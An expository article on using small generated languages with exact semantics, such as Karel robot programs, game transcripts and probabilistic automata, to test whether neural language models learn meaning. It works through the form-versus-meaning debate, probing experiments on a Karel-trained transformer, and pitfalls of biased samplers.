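# Small Generated Languages with Known Semantics as Testbeds for What Neural Models Learn about Meaning

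## Why meaning is hard to study in natural text

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. It works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Nothing in this procedure refers to what the text is about. Does the network still learn what the text means, or only which words tend to follow which?

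Word statistics and meaning may be less separate than they seem. In the 1950s the linguist Zellig Harris proposed the distributional hypothesis, which holds that the contexts a word occurs in are a guide to its meaning. If Harris was right, word statistics already carry some meaning, and the question is how much and what kind.

Some researchers study what models learn about meaning by replacing English with a small language whose sentences have meanings that a computer can work out exactly. Suppose a robot stands on an open grid, facing north, and obeys commands such as `move` and `turnRight`. These commands form a domain-specific language (DSL), a small formal language made for one kind of task. Its grammar is the rules that determine which strings of commands are well formed. Its formal semantics is the explicit rules that assign a meaning to each string. For example, `turnRight` rotates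 the robot a quarter turn clockwise, and `move` advances it one square. The world state is the situation at a given moment, here the robot's position and direction. From this starting state, `turnRight move turnRight` always leaves the robot one square east of where it began, facing south.

The direction alone behaves like a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with finitely many states in which each symbol leads from the current state to exactly one next state. The four states are the compass directions. `turnRight` changes north to east, east to south, and so on, while `move` leaves the direction unchanged.

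Two more terms concern the network. Its hidden state is the set of numbers inside it at a given token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property, such as the robot's direction, from hidden states. If a probe can do this for programs it has not seen before, the hidden states carry information about the direction. (It takes further work to show that the network, and not the probe, did the interpreting.)

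### The dispute over form and meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument that a model cannot learn meaning from form alone. It defines form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. This relation is written M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. Understanding means getting from e to i. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays the same whenever the expression is used. A listener who hears e reconstructs s, then combines it with knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker to arrive at i.

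Bender and Koller argue that a language model's training data lacks the signal needed to learn M or C, because it contains only the expressions, not the intents or conventional meanings. They present this as a limit in principle, which more text would not remove.

In Bender and Koller's (2020) thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the line and answers in one speaker's place. It handles small talk well, but then the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it can only give a reply that followed similar wording before. When she asks for help against an angry bear, it cannot give a useful answer.

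Bender and Koller also give a version of their argument with programs, which matters more for small generated languages. In it, a language model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and is then asked to execute a program. They think the request is plainly unfair because the code alone does not include information on how to run it. Colleagues objected that code on GitHub contains unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could pick up the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. They hold that such a learner has partial grounding in addition to form.

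Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, stated the opposing hypothesis bluntly in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". He reasoned that the world that produces text shapes its statistics, so a network that has to compress those statistics must capture something of that world. For example, if the training text shows the robot's grid before and after each program, a network that keeps track of the robot will predict the second grid better than one that only counts which tokens occur together. But a real network only has to predict well enough to lower its training error, and a patchwork of local regularities may lower that error considerably before tracking the world becomes worthwhile. How much it can do so is an empirical question.

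Philosophers have offered other replies to the octopus thought experiment. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) separates two questions that it conflates: whether a model understands expressions and whether it has internal representations of things outside language. Some defenders of such representations argue that relations among the vectors inside a model may mirror relations among things in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence of this sort, namely that researchers can map word vectors from language models onto vectors from vision models accurately enough to retrieve the matching visual concept. The two sides disagree about whether matching structure amounts to knowing what a word refers to.

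In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, cited in *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023), 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computation, understand language in a non-trivial sense. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field as deeply divided.

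The progress of language models has not settled whether a system can learn meaning from form alone. Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2 in 2019 and got back "You're not going to get away with this!", a result that is now only of historical interest. They also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing and tries to tell machine from human. Language models have since passed a Turing test, and Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, takes proficient use of this kind as the proper standard for judging them. But Cheng and Cotterell point out in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) that developers now routinely add training on human preference judgments, which carry a signal about successful communication that raw text lacks.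 A sceptic can therefore attribute the models' success to this extra signal and still maintain that form alone is not enough.

### What a natural corpus cannot provide

A model that has read "She put the cup back on the" will rate "shelf" and "table" as likely next words and "cloud" as unlikely. It could make the same prediction either because its hidden state represents a cup that someone picked up and is now returning to where it stood, or just because "shelf" often follows "back on the" in text.

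A probe could in theory tell them apart, but it needs a correct label for every prefix, and no set of rules can compute the world state from a prefix of English. After "She put the cup", the cup's location is still open, because the sentence could continue with "in the sink" or "to her lips". From the full sentence, "She put the cup back on the shelf", a reader learns that the cup is on a shelf and, from "back", that it was there before. The reader still does not know which cup or which shelf, or whether the sentence comes from a diary, a novel or an English exercise. Annotators could write down their best guesses, but the experiment would then measure agreement with annotators. For the robot, the rules give one correct answer after every command.

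Another obstacle is that a model may answer correctly because it memorized its training text. Millière and Buckner illustrate this worry with Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses flawlessly by looking up answers that a large team prepared in advance. Experiments show that neural networks can memorize the labels of millions of items even when the labels are random. So when a model correctly answers "Where is the cup now?", a researcher must first rule out that the training text contained the same story, or one that differs only in the object. This is impossible without the text, and GPT-4's developers have not disclosed what it was trained on. Even with the text, finding every near-paraphrase would be very hard, because models of GPT-4's generation trained on trillions of tokens.

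A model can also get right answers from cues unrelated to meaning. Bender and Koller describe how BERT, a language model, did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension in 2019. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with one part negated, so that the telltale words appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, and BERT's score fell to chance. They could correct the test because it was small, but nobody can balance all of English this way.

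I think the biggest obstacle to explaining *why* a model learns something is that we can't change one property of English while holding everything else fixed. Suppose a model tracks the cup only because writers so often mention its location again later. We could test this by training a second model on English without the later mentions, but deleting those sentences would also shorten the texts, shift the vocabulary and thin out some genres more than others. A cleaner experiment would swap the meanings of "put" and "take" without changing the text. We could do this in a DSL by editing two rules, but English has no such rules to edit.

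Cheng and Cotterell worked with both natural and artificial languages, which makes the difference easy to see. They asked how well a decoder can recover a speaker's meaning from an utterance without its context. For one set of tests they built six artificial languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols, all equally frequent. They varied how much information a symbol carries about the meaning, from zero to the maximum of log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. In each language, the symbol and context together determine the meaning completely.

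For a natural-language counterpart to their artificial languages, Cheng and Cotterell used Mandarin, whose speakers may drop a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious. Their data consisted of 904,996 short utterances from television subtitles, of which 20.3% lacked the pronoun. The dataset did not include the scenes, so they had to assume, reasonably, that a Mandarin speaker watching the programme would recover the missing word with little difficulty, whereas the corresponding fact holds by construction in the artificial languages. They also could not vary Mandarin's informativeness to test its effect.

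A drawback of this kind of control, as Bender and Koller noted in the same 2020 paper, is that we cannot assume the language in an artificial task resembles real language in its distribution. The external validity of a result from a small testbed is the degree to which it holds for other models, languages and training data, and even a perfectly controlled experiment can have very little external validity.

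### Which meaning the experiments measure

"Meaning" covers several things. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) divides the computational approaches into formal semantics, grounded semantics (which ties words to perception and experience), and distributional semantics (which starts from the contexts in which words appear). The testbeds take their standard of correctness from formal semantics. They measure denotation, which is what an expression picks out or does under the rules. For a command, this is the change it makes to the world state.

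In natural text, what a speaker intends can differ from what the words conventionally mean. Cheng and Cotterell borrow an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" The conventional meaning is just a slab, but the builder is asking someone to bring one over. Bender and Koller remark that this distinction matters less for programming languages, where they equate a program's meaning with the function from its inputs to its outputs. In a generated corpus there is no such difference, because a random sampler wrote the programs and nobody meant anything by them.

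A positive result from a robot on a grid therefore bears on the relation C, or its Java equivalent, but not on M. It still concerns something outside language in Bender and Koller's sense, since they allow communicative intents to be about abstract worlds such as bank accounts and computer file systems. The definition of meaning also affects conclusions about large models. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the octopus argument has force if meaning requires reference, the link from a word to its object. If meaning also includes what Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the thought that an expression conveys, then a model's internal representations may well carry some meaning.

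### From a teaching language to a testbed

The robot on the grid began as a classroom aid. Richard Pattis published *Karel the Robot* in 1981 and used the language in his courses at Stanford. He named it after Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot". Beginners had only a handful of commands to learn and could watch what each one did. In one type of exercise, students receive pairs of grids and must write a single program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second.

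Devlin, Bunel and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Program Meta-Induction*, gave neural networks a variant of this exercise. They needed far more examples than a teacher could write, so they generated them. A sampler expanded Karel's grammar from the top, choosing uniformly among the options at each step, to produce programs of up to 20 statements. It then placed the robot, markers and obstacles at random on grids between 2 and 20 squares on a side, and they ran each program to get the output grid. If the robot hit an obstacle or never moved, they discarded the example and drew a new grid.

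Their networks took a few input and output grids and predicted the output for a new input without writing a program, a task known as program induction. Karel soon became a standard benchmark for research on program synthesis, where the system must produce the program itself. In both lines of work, success meant a correct output, regardless of what happened inside the network.

By 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a network on transcripts of Othello games and searched its activations for the state of the board. Jin and Rinard similarly trained a language model on a million generated programs in Karel, a language for controlling a robot, and probed its hidden states for the robot's direction. They chose programs because the language's semantics defines exactly what each one means.

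Jin and Rinard's training text also contained five pairs of input and output grids, written as tokens, before each program. This is the unit-test case that Bender and Koller had partly conceded. They argue that such pairs help only a learner already equipped to interpret them, and that the pairs then count as grounding. Jin and Rinard reply that their network had no built-in way to interpret the grids and was trained to predict them as ordinary text. The experiment does not resolve the original Java challenge, which involves code with no inputs or outputs.

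## How a small language with known meaning is built

The robot language in the later version of Jin and Rinard's experiment, *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), has three grammar rules. A program is a header followed by a statement. A statement is either one command or two statements joined by a semicolon. A command is `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` or `pickMarker`. Any sequence of commands is therefore legal, so there are 5ᴸ programs with L commands, and about 12.2 million programs with six to ten commands.

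In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) kept Karel's conditionals and loops, such as `repeat(4)` and `while(noMarkersPresent)`. Jin and Rinard left them out, so each command in their programs produces exactly one world state. A command inside `repeat(4)` runs four times and can produce a different state each time.

An interpreter is a computer program that applies the formal semantics. Given the world state sᵢ₋₁ and the next command cᵢ, it returns the new world state, sᵢ = exec(cᵢ, sᵢ₋₁). Repeating this step from the starting world s₀ produces the trace, the sequence of world states that the program passes through. Jin and Rinard define a program's meaning as the collection of its traces, one for each possible starting world.

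The rules must also define what happens when a command can't be carried out, such as `move` when the robot faces a wall. In Jin and Rinard's language, `move` does nothing in that case, and `pickMarker` does nothing on a square without markers. Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, treated both as errors, so some programs could not run in some worlds. They warn that discarding the failures filters the corpus in ways that are hard to predict. For instance, a program with many `move` commands will crash more often on a crowded grid, so the remaining examples will tend to pair such programs with open grids.

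A sampler draws the programs and the starting worlds. Bunel and colleagues removed programs that had no visible effect or contained pointless steps, such as a left turn straight after a right turn. For each remaining program, they drew many grids and kept six, chosen so that every conditional was used at least once. They used five to show the network what the program should do and held out the sixth as a test. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) goes further and draws a new artificial language for every training sequence, so the network has to infer the rules from the tokens it has already seen.

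### One program worked by hand

For example, the robot might start on an empty 3 by 3 grid, with columns numbered from the west and rows from the south. It begins at column 2, row 1, facing north, and runs `move, turnRight, move, putMarker`.

| After | Robot's square | Direction | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | column 2, row 1 | north | none |
| `move` | column 2, row 2 | north | none |
| `turnRight` | column 2, row 2 | east | none |
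| `move` | column 3, row 2 | east | none |
| `putMarker` | column 3, row 2 | east | one, at column 3, row 2 |

A language model needs this as a string of tokens. Jin and Rinard go through the grid row by row and write one token per square. If a dot stands for an empty square, `N` and `E` for the robot facing north or east, and the northern row comes first, the training text for this example is:

```
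. . . . . . . N .
. . . . . E . . .
move turnRight move putMarker
```

The marker is missing from the last world because, in Jin and Rinard's encoding, the robot's token covers any markers on its square. The world therefore looks the same as it would without `putMarker`. Adding `turnLeft, move` to the program would make the marker visible, because the robot would step off it. Jin and Rinard ignore covered markers when they judge whether a program is correct. Bunel and colleagues avoid the problem by describing each square with 16 separate values, for things like "robot facing east", "obstacle" and "one marker", so that a robot and a marker can both appear.

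The text also leaves out the three worlds between the first and the last. A reader who knew the rules could work out those worlds from the first world and the commands. The two printed worlds alone would not be enough, because other programs also connect them. For example, `turnRight, move, turnLeft, move, turnRight` takes the robot through column 3, row 1 to the same place. Bunel and colleagues call this program aliasing, and showing several pairs of worlds for each program reduces it.

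The choice of what to include in the training text determines what the experiment can test. *The Shape of a Program* (2026) gives a network whole traces because the goal is to recover the program that produced them. If a probe found the world state in such a network, the network might have copied it from the text. If the text instead contained only commands, drawn at random with equal probability, swapping the meanings of `move` and `turnLeft` would not change the corpus, so no learner could discover which was which. Jin and Rinard's text falls between these extremes. It includes the first and last worlds, which provide evidence about the rules, but omits the worlds that the probe looks for.

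### What counts as the state in other testbeds

Text can provide evidence about a world without printing the world itself. In a game, for example, the position restricts which moves are legal, so a list of moves alone carries information about the board.

| Family | World state | What the text contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid programs | Robot, markers and obstacles | First and last worlds, commands | Worlds in between |
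| Game transcripts | Pieces on the board, or runners and score | Moves or plays | Every position |
| Route directions | Current intersection and destination | Origin, destination, turns | Map and intersections passed |
| Command languages | Actions that the command calls for | Command and its actions | Rules linking words to actions |
| Arithmetic | Value of the expression | Expression and answer | Intermediate values |
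| Logic puzzles | Arrangements still possible | Statements | The list of arrangements |

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello, in which a player places a disc and flips the opponent's discs trapped in a line between it and another of the player's discs. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. A token identifies the square but not the player or the discs that flip, so a network that tracks the board has to infer both.

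In *Who's on First?*, Demeter and Downey built similar datasets, called SimPlified Language Activity Traces (SPLAT), from chess and baseball. They wanted the exact rules of an artificial language and a distribution that no experimenter had designed. The chess data contains about 850,000 games between strong players on Lichess, and the baseball data contains about 32,000 Major League games. A knight's move from g1 to f3 becomes the single token `g1f3`. They avoided standard chess notation because it often gives only the destination, so a reader needs the position to know which piece moved. The chess state has 64 variables, one per square, each with 13 possible values. A short symbolic program updates these variables after every move, as the interpreter does for the robot.

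Demeter and Downey trained small networks on chess and baseball games, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on questions about the position. A transformer, the network design behind today's language models, correctly named what stood on a given square in 97.6% of chess questions and scored 79.8% on the corresponding baseball questions. Random guessing scored 39.1% for chess and 36.1% for baseball. However, the fine-tuning examples included the correct answers, so the state was no longer hidden. When they skipped the training on games and used only the questions, the transformer scored 97.2% for chess and 82.9% for baseball. These results show that a transformer can learn to track a game from labelled examples, but they give little evidence about what it learns from predicting moves.

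A measurement from before fine-tuning is more informative. The chess transformer gave only 2.0% of its probability to moves that the piece could normally make but that the position blocked, for instance because a pawn stood in the way. To avoid such moves, it needed some information about where the other pieces were. The scores themselves are out of date, since GPT-2 was the most advanced network Demeter and Downey tested.

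In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of New York taxi rides, using either short routes or random walks. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections, and each state combines the current intersection with the destination, so the corresponding deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has about 21 million states.

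Vafa and colleagues also used a seating puzzle in which the state is the set of arrangements that fit all the statements so far. With three people and three seats, there are six arrangements at the start. The statement "A is sitting in seat 1" leaves two of them. "B is two seats away from C" would then be illegal, because it contradicts both.

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a command language whose 13 words form commands such as "jump left", which means LTURN JUMP. Shin and colleagues' Calculator language consists of arithmetic expressions, and the network has to predict the last digit of the result. For `5+4*(2+3)`, which equals 25, the answer is 5. Neither language has a board or map, and the training data gives the meaning of each complete expression directly, so both are better suited to testing whether a network can work out new combinations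 than whether it discovers a hidden state.

### What the design buys

The interpreter can label every prefix of a grid program, a game or a route, but labeling prefixes works less well for the other families. The arithmetic prefix `5+4*` has no value yet. In SCAN, "jump left after walk" means that the agent walks first, so the prefix "jump left" does not determine the first action.

Researchers also know everything in the corpus, which lets them check for memorization. Othello has four possible opening moves. Li and colleagues removed all games with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data and then tested the network on games it could not have seen. The move it ranked highest was illegal 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% after training on all openings. Some of the boards could still have appeared in training, because different games can reach the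 same position. Demeter and Downey measured how far each test position was from the nearest position in the fine-tuning data. For chess, accuracy on naming pieces and on judging who was ahead stayed high even for the most distant positions, which counts against memorization.

Data is rarely scarce. Li and colleagues generated 20 million random Othello games for training, while their championship dataset held about 140,000 games. SCAN is an exception. Its grammar has no recursion, so it generates only 20,910 commands.

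The greatest advantage of a small generated language is that researchers can change one property and keep the rest. Rerunning the same programs under different rules is easy, but the frequencies of commands or patterns are harder to isolate, because changing one usually changes something else.

### Controlling how often a pattern occurs

Researchers can misjudge how many examples of a pattern a network needs, even when they know the language completely. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) show that this can happen when researchers generate many corpora, train a network on each, and plot the network's error against the number of times the pattern happened to occur.

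Probabilistic finite automata, which are finite-state machines with a probability attached to each transition, generate the strings. One automaton produces either a run of a's or a string that starts with b and contains an odd number of b's. A single probability determines how often each kind appears. Raising the share of odd-b strings gives the network more examples of them to learn from, but it also changes the average string length in the corpus, so either change could explain an improvement in the network's performance.

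Snæbjarnarson and colleagues therefore leave the automaton and its probabilities unchanged and draw a corpus of K strings in which the target occurs exactly N times. Let M be the network's error, D the corpus, and P the set of corpora with N occurrences of the target. The usual method estimates E[M | D ∈ P], which gives more weight to automata that are more likely to produce N occurrences. This controlled sampling estimates E[M | do(D ∈ P)], where "do" marks an intervention and every automaton keeps its original weight.

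Drawing corpora of K strings at random until one has exactly N occurrences of a target transition would work in principle, but the chance of success shrinks exponentially as N moves away from the expected number. The algorithm instead replaces each transition's probability with a list giving the probability of zero occurrences, one occurrence, and so on. A target transition with probability 0.3 becomes (0, 0.3), and an ordinary transition with probability 0.5 becomes (0.5, 0). Taking one after the other gives (0, 0.15), which means one occurrence with probability 0.15. Summing over all paths from a state gives the probability of each number of further occurrences. The algorithm then divides the N occurrences among the K strings and builds each string step by step, adjusting the probabilities so that the string contains its assigned number.

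Error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the network's next-symbol probabilities match the automaton's and grows as the two differ more. It is computed separately for the targeted state or symbol because an average over the whole language could hide a failure there.

One experiment used 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols, and set the number of times a symbol occurred for 97 of them. In the uncontrolled corpora, the error on a symbol first rose as the symbol became more common, peaking near 250 occurrences. When the counts were set, the error fell from the start. The rise in the uncontrolled corpora came from differences between the automata, because those that seldom produced the symbol were easier to learn.

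The two methods also disagreed when Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used a single 40-state automaton and varied only its probabilities. At low counts, the errors for some states differed by a factor of about ten. On the odd-b strings, controlled sampling gave a clear comparison between a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. With more examples, the transformer's error levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's.

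These numbers may not carry over to other networks, since Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained each design at only one size. They also trained on the automaton's exact probabilities for every possible next symbol, whereas an ordinary language model is trained only on the symbol that actually came next. Their criticism of uncontrolled comparisons does not depend on either choice.

### When the sampler misleads

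Shin and colleagues found a more basic problem: a network trained on randomly generated Karel data can fail when the grids are distributed differently. They retrained Bunel and colleagues' network, which writes a program from five pairs of input and output grids, and it solved 73.52% of the original test problems. When they kept the test programs but replaced the grids, spreading the grid size and the numbers of walls and markers evenly over their ranges, accuracy fell to 27.9%. On grids with markers on 85% of the squares, mostly in large piles, it fell to 0.04%.

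The programs were also skewed. The network had scored 99.24% on test programs without loops or conditionals. When Shin and colleagues drew new programs of this kind, it solved 73.06% of those with eight commands but only 16% of those with one command, which should be the easiest. Every program in the original data had at least two commands and at least one `move`.

Their remedy is to choose a property, such as program length, and thin out its common values. If P(x) is the share of generated examples with value x, the sampler keeps an example with probability

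(minimum share + ε) / (P(x) + ε),

where ε is a small number that trades evenness for speed. Suppose 80% of programs contain one loop and the rarest kind, with three loops, makes up 5%. With ε = 0, the sampler keeps every three-loop program and one in sixteen of the one-loop programs. For the grids, they could simply draw the properties evenly from the start.

Training on the new grids raised the score from 0.04% to 68.99%, and the network scored between 57% and 80% on all twelve of their specialized test sets. The gains were much less convincing on 36 exercises written for human students, of which the retrained network solved 7, compared with 4 before. When Shin and colleagues also varied the number of example grids during training, the network trained on the original data solved 12 exercises and the one trained on the new data solved 11. Adding 20,000 loop-free programs of each length from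 1 to 20 raised the score on single commands only from 16% to 20%, so the missing short programs cannot have been the main cause of that failure. The method also depends on the researcher guessing which properties matter.

The problem affects any study that uses one sampler for both training and testing, even if its networks are newer than those of 2019. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that the network has learned the rules. A skewed sampler can also inflate a probe's score. If each of the five commands is equally likely, about 17% of eight-command programs contain no `move`. A probe that always answers "the robot is on its starting square" will be right about the final position at least that often.

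### Hand-written grammars and altered natural text

Researchers can also make an artificial language by applying rules to a natural corpus, for example to reverse the word order. *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) compares this with writing a grammar from scratch. An altered corpus keeps the richness of real language, but it also keeps many properties that the researcher did not choose, and the rules may introduce errors. Writing a grammar gives the researcher more control, but a less thorough grammar produces a less realistic language.

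One study uses a grammar with five binary switches, which control features such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns. The switches give 2⁵ = 32 languages with the same words, so two languages can differ only in the position of adjectives. A typical sentence is "Tom ga chased Jerry o", where "ga" marks the subject and "o" the object. This is enough to test whether some word orders are easier to learn than others, but not to study meaning, because there is no interpreter to compute what the sentences mean.

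Altered natural text has the same gap. Game records combine some advantages of both methods, because human players supply the frequencies and the rules determine the position after every move. But they exist only for activities whose rules someone can write down in full.

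## Finding program states inside a model trained on Karel programs

Jin and Rinard searched the hidden states of their Karel model for the intermediate worlds that its training text leaves out.

The published version of the study uses 500,000 random programs, half as many as the first version, and each program has six to ten commands. Each program follows five before-and-after pairs of 8 by 8 grids. A grid takes 64 tokens, so a training example contains 640 grid tokens and at most ten commands.

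Tracking the worlds in between could help the model predict those commands. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024), a follow-up to the study, gives a simple example. If the robot is one square short of its position in the second grid, `move` is a good guess for the next command. But to make that guess, the model has to work out where the earlier commands have left the robot.

The model is a transformer with 350 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It uses the CodeGen design from earlier work on models that write code, but Jin and Rinard trained it from scratch, so it had never processed English, Java or anything else outside this corpus. Training covered 2.5 billion tokens, about six passes through the corpus, and took eight days on a single graphics processor. The model is tiny by today's standards, but a positive answer would still matter because the question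 is whether next-token prediction can produce a representation of the world state at all.

### From repetition to correct programs

During training, Jin and Rinard repeatedly tested the model on new sets of five grid pairs. The model wrote a program for each set, always taking the most probable next token. A program was correct if it turned all five starting grids into the final grids they were paired with. The programs used to make the test grids had one to ten commands, so some were shorter than any program in the training text.

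The model's output went through three phases. At first it was highly repetitive, and about 10% of the programs were correct, presumably because a stock program happens to solve some easy cases. Next, the programs became more varied and came to resemble those in the corpus, while the share of correct ones rose to about 25%. In the last phase, that share climbed to 92.4%.

Jin and Rinard call these phases babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin compares them to the stages in which a child learns to speak. The comparison is loose because any sequence of commands is legal, which leaves almost no syntax to acquire. In the middle phase, the model mostly learned what a typical program looks like. The order of the phases is therefore weak evidence about whether models of English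 learn form before meaning.

For test grids made with programs of six to ten commands, the model also wrote programs that were shorter on average than the originals, and its programs became shorter as more of them became correct. Random programs contain wasted commands, so a shorter program can often do the same job. A model that only copied the style of the corpus would have kept the wasted commands. Jin and Rinard caution that always choosing the most probable token may explain part of the difference in length.

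### Reading the world state

To train a probe, Jin and Rinard needed hidden states labelled with the correct world states. They let the model write programs and recorded its hidden state before each new command, averaging over all the transformer's layers to get one list of numbers per step. The interpreter supplied the matching world states.

The probes had to predict three features of that world state: the robot's position, its direction, and whether an obstacle was directly ahead. The simplest, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the hidden-state numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. The other two first pass the numbers through one or two layers of artificial neurons, so they can also use combinations that a weighted sum misses. Jin and Rinard trained all three on 100,000 traces and tested them on traces from new grids.

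The paper's semantic content score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. For example, after the first command of a program, the linear probe was right about the direction 46.7% of the time, the position 85.0% and the obstacle 73.7%. The score is the cube root of 0.467 × 0.850 × 0.737, or about 66.4%. An ordinary average would be 68.5%, which is higher because a low accuracy on one feature reduces it less.

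These are the scores at the end of training, in percent:

| World state to predict | Linear probe | One-layer probe | Two-layer probe | Repeating the current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the last command written | 64.4 | 83.6 | 85.6 | |
| Current | 63.2 | 79.1 | 82.3 | (given) |
| One step ahead | 61.1 | 75.1 | 79.2 | 83.9 |
| Two steps ahead | 60.1 | 72.5 | 77.3 | 75.6 |

Jin and Rinard use "current" state to mean the world that results from the command the model is about to write, and they pair each hidden state with that world. A probe for the current state therefore has to detect the model's next choice as well as the robot's situation so far. This helps explain why all three probes did slightly better on the world after the last command already written.

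The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing would be right. The obstacle question has only two answers, so even a probe that ignores the hidden state can be right at least half the time. After one random command, the robot will still be on its starting square at least four times in five. Direction is a better test because it has four possible answers. Over the first five commands, the two-layer probe was right about direction 87% to 89% of the time, while the linear probe was right only 47% to 52% of the time. Weighted sums therefore can't extract most of the readable information about direction.

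### Recall or inference

A model might produce the right intermediate world by recalling it from the training text. The world after `turnRight, move` is an intermediate state of `turnRight, move, turnLeft` and also the final state of the two-command program. If the training text had included the shorter program, the model could have learned the answer from that program's second grids, which show the final states.

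Jin and Rinard ruled out this shortcut for the start of each program by leaving programs with fewer than six commands out of the training text, so the text never shows a world labelled as the result of one to five commands. The two-layer probe still read the position correctly 93.3% of the time after one command and 74.9% of the time after five. At eight commands, which the training text does cover, accuracy fell to 62.9%. This steady decline would occur if the model follows the program command by command and its errors accumulate, but also if positions became harder to guess as the robot moved further.

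There are also signs of recall. The linear probe's accuracy on direction jumps from 51.5% after five commands to 59.9% after six, the first length at which the training text shows results. Only 15,625 programs have six commands. If all five lengths were equally common, each of these programs appeared about six times in the corpus, with five grid pairs each time. The final direction depends only on the starting direction and the turns, so most of the answers had probably appeared in training. Accuracy on position, which also depends on walls that differ from grid to grid, shows no such jump.

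Because the corpus has no short programs, the text also may not determine the early worlds, as Jin and Rinard discuss in *Latent Causal Probing*. If a corpus contained only one program, in which `turnRight` follows `putMarker`, one could suppose that `putMarker` sends the robot to a random square and that `turnRight` brings it back, places the marker and then turns it. These rules produce the same final world as the real ones but a different world in between. A larger corpus excludes many such alternatives, but a learner may still need some preference for simple rules to infer the right early worlds.

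### The rise in probe scores during training

Jin and Rinard also trained probes on versions of the model saved during training and compared the probes' scores with the share of correct programs. Over the second half of training, the scores and the share of correct programs rose together. A straight-line fit between them accounts for 90% of the variation in the linear probe's score for the current state, 89% for the one-layer probe and 82% for the two-layer probe.

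The fit is impressive, but the reported p-values correspond to only nine saved versions (checkpoints) of one model. Almost any two quantities that improve steadily over nine checkpoints will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated.

The model's programs also changed during training, which can distort the scores because each probe learned from programs the model wrote at that stage. In the repetitive phase, the probes did surprisingly well because the model wrote so few different programs that a probe could learn what each one does. Scores then fell to their lowest point as the output became more varied. Later, the programs became shorter, which may account for some of the rise in scores in the second half of training, because the robot's position is easier to read early in a program. A comparison with alternative semantics, a second set of meaning rules applied to the same programs,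 partly addresses this problem.

### Worlds the program has not reached

Jin and Rinard also claim that the hidden states contain information about later program states, which they take as a sign that the model encodes what it "intends" to write. To test this, they compared the probes with a baseline that is given the exact current state and predicts that it will not change. They argue that this is the best possible prediction without any information about the coming commands.

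One step ahead, all three probes did worse than the baseline. The two-layer probe scored 79.2%, compared with 83.9% for the baseline. Two steps ahead, the two-layer probe scored 77.3% and the baseline 75.6%, but the other two probes still did worse than the baseline. The claim to have beaten the baseline therefore rests on one probe's 1.7-point lead at two steps ahead.

The comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage, however, because they have to read the current state from the hidden state and often get it wrong. Suppose the two-layer probe could extract only the current state, at its usual 82.3% accuracy, and always gave that as its prediction. If its errors were independent of the robot's later changes and seldom cancelled them out, it would score about 69% (0.823 × 0.839) one step ahead and 62% two steps ahead. It actually scored 10 and 15 points higher. Its score also fell by only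 1.9 points between one and two steps ahead, while the baseline's fell by 8.3. The hidden states therefore probably contain some information about later states.

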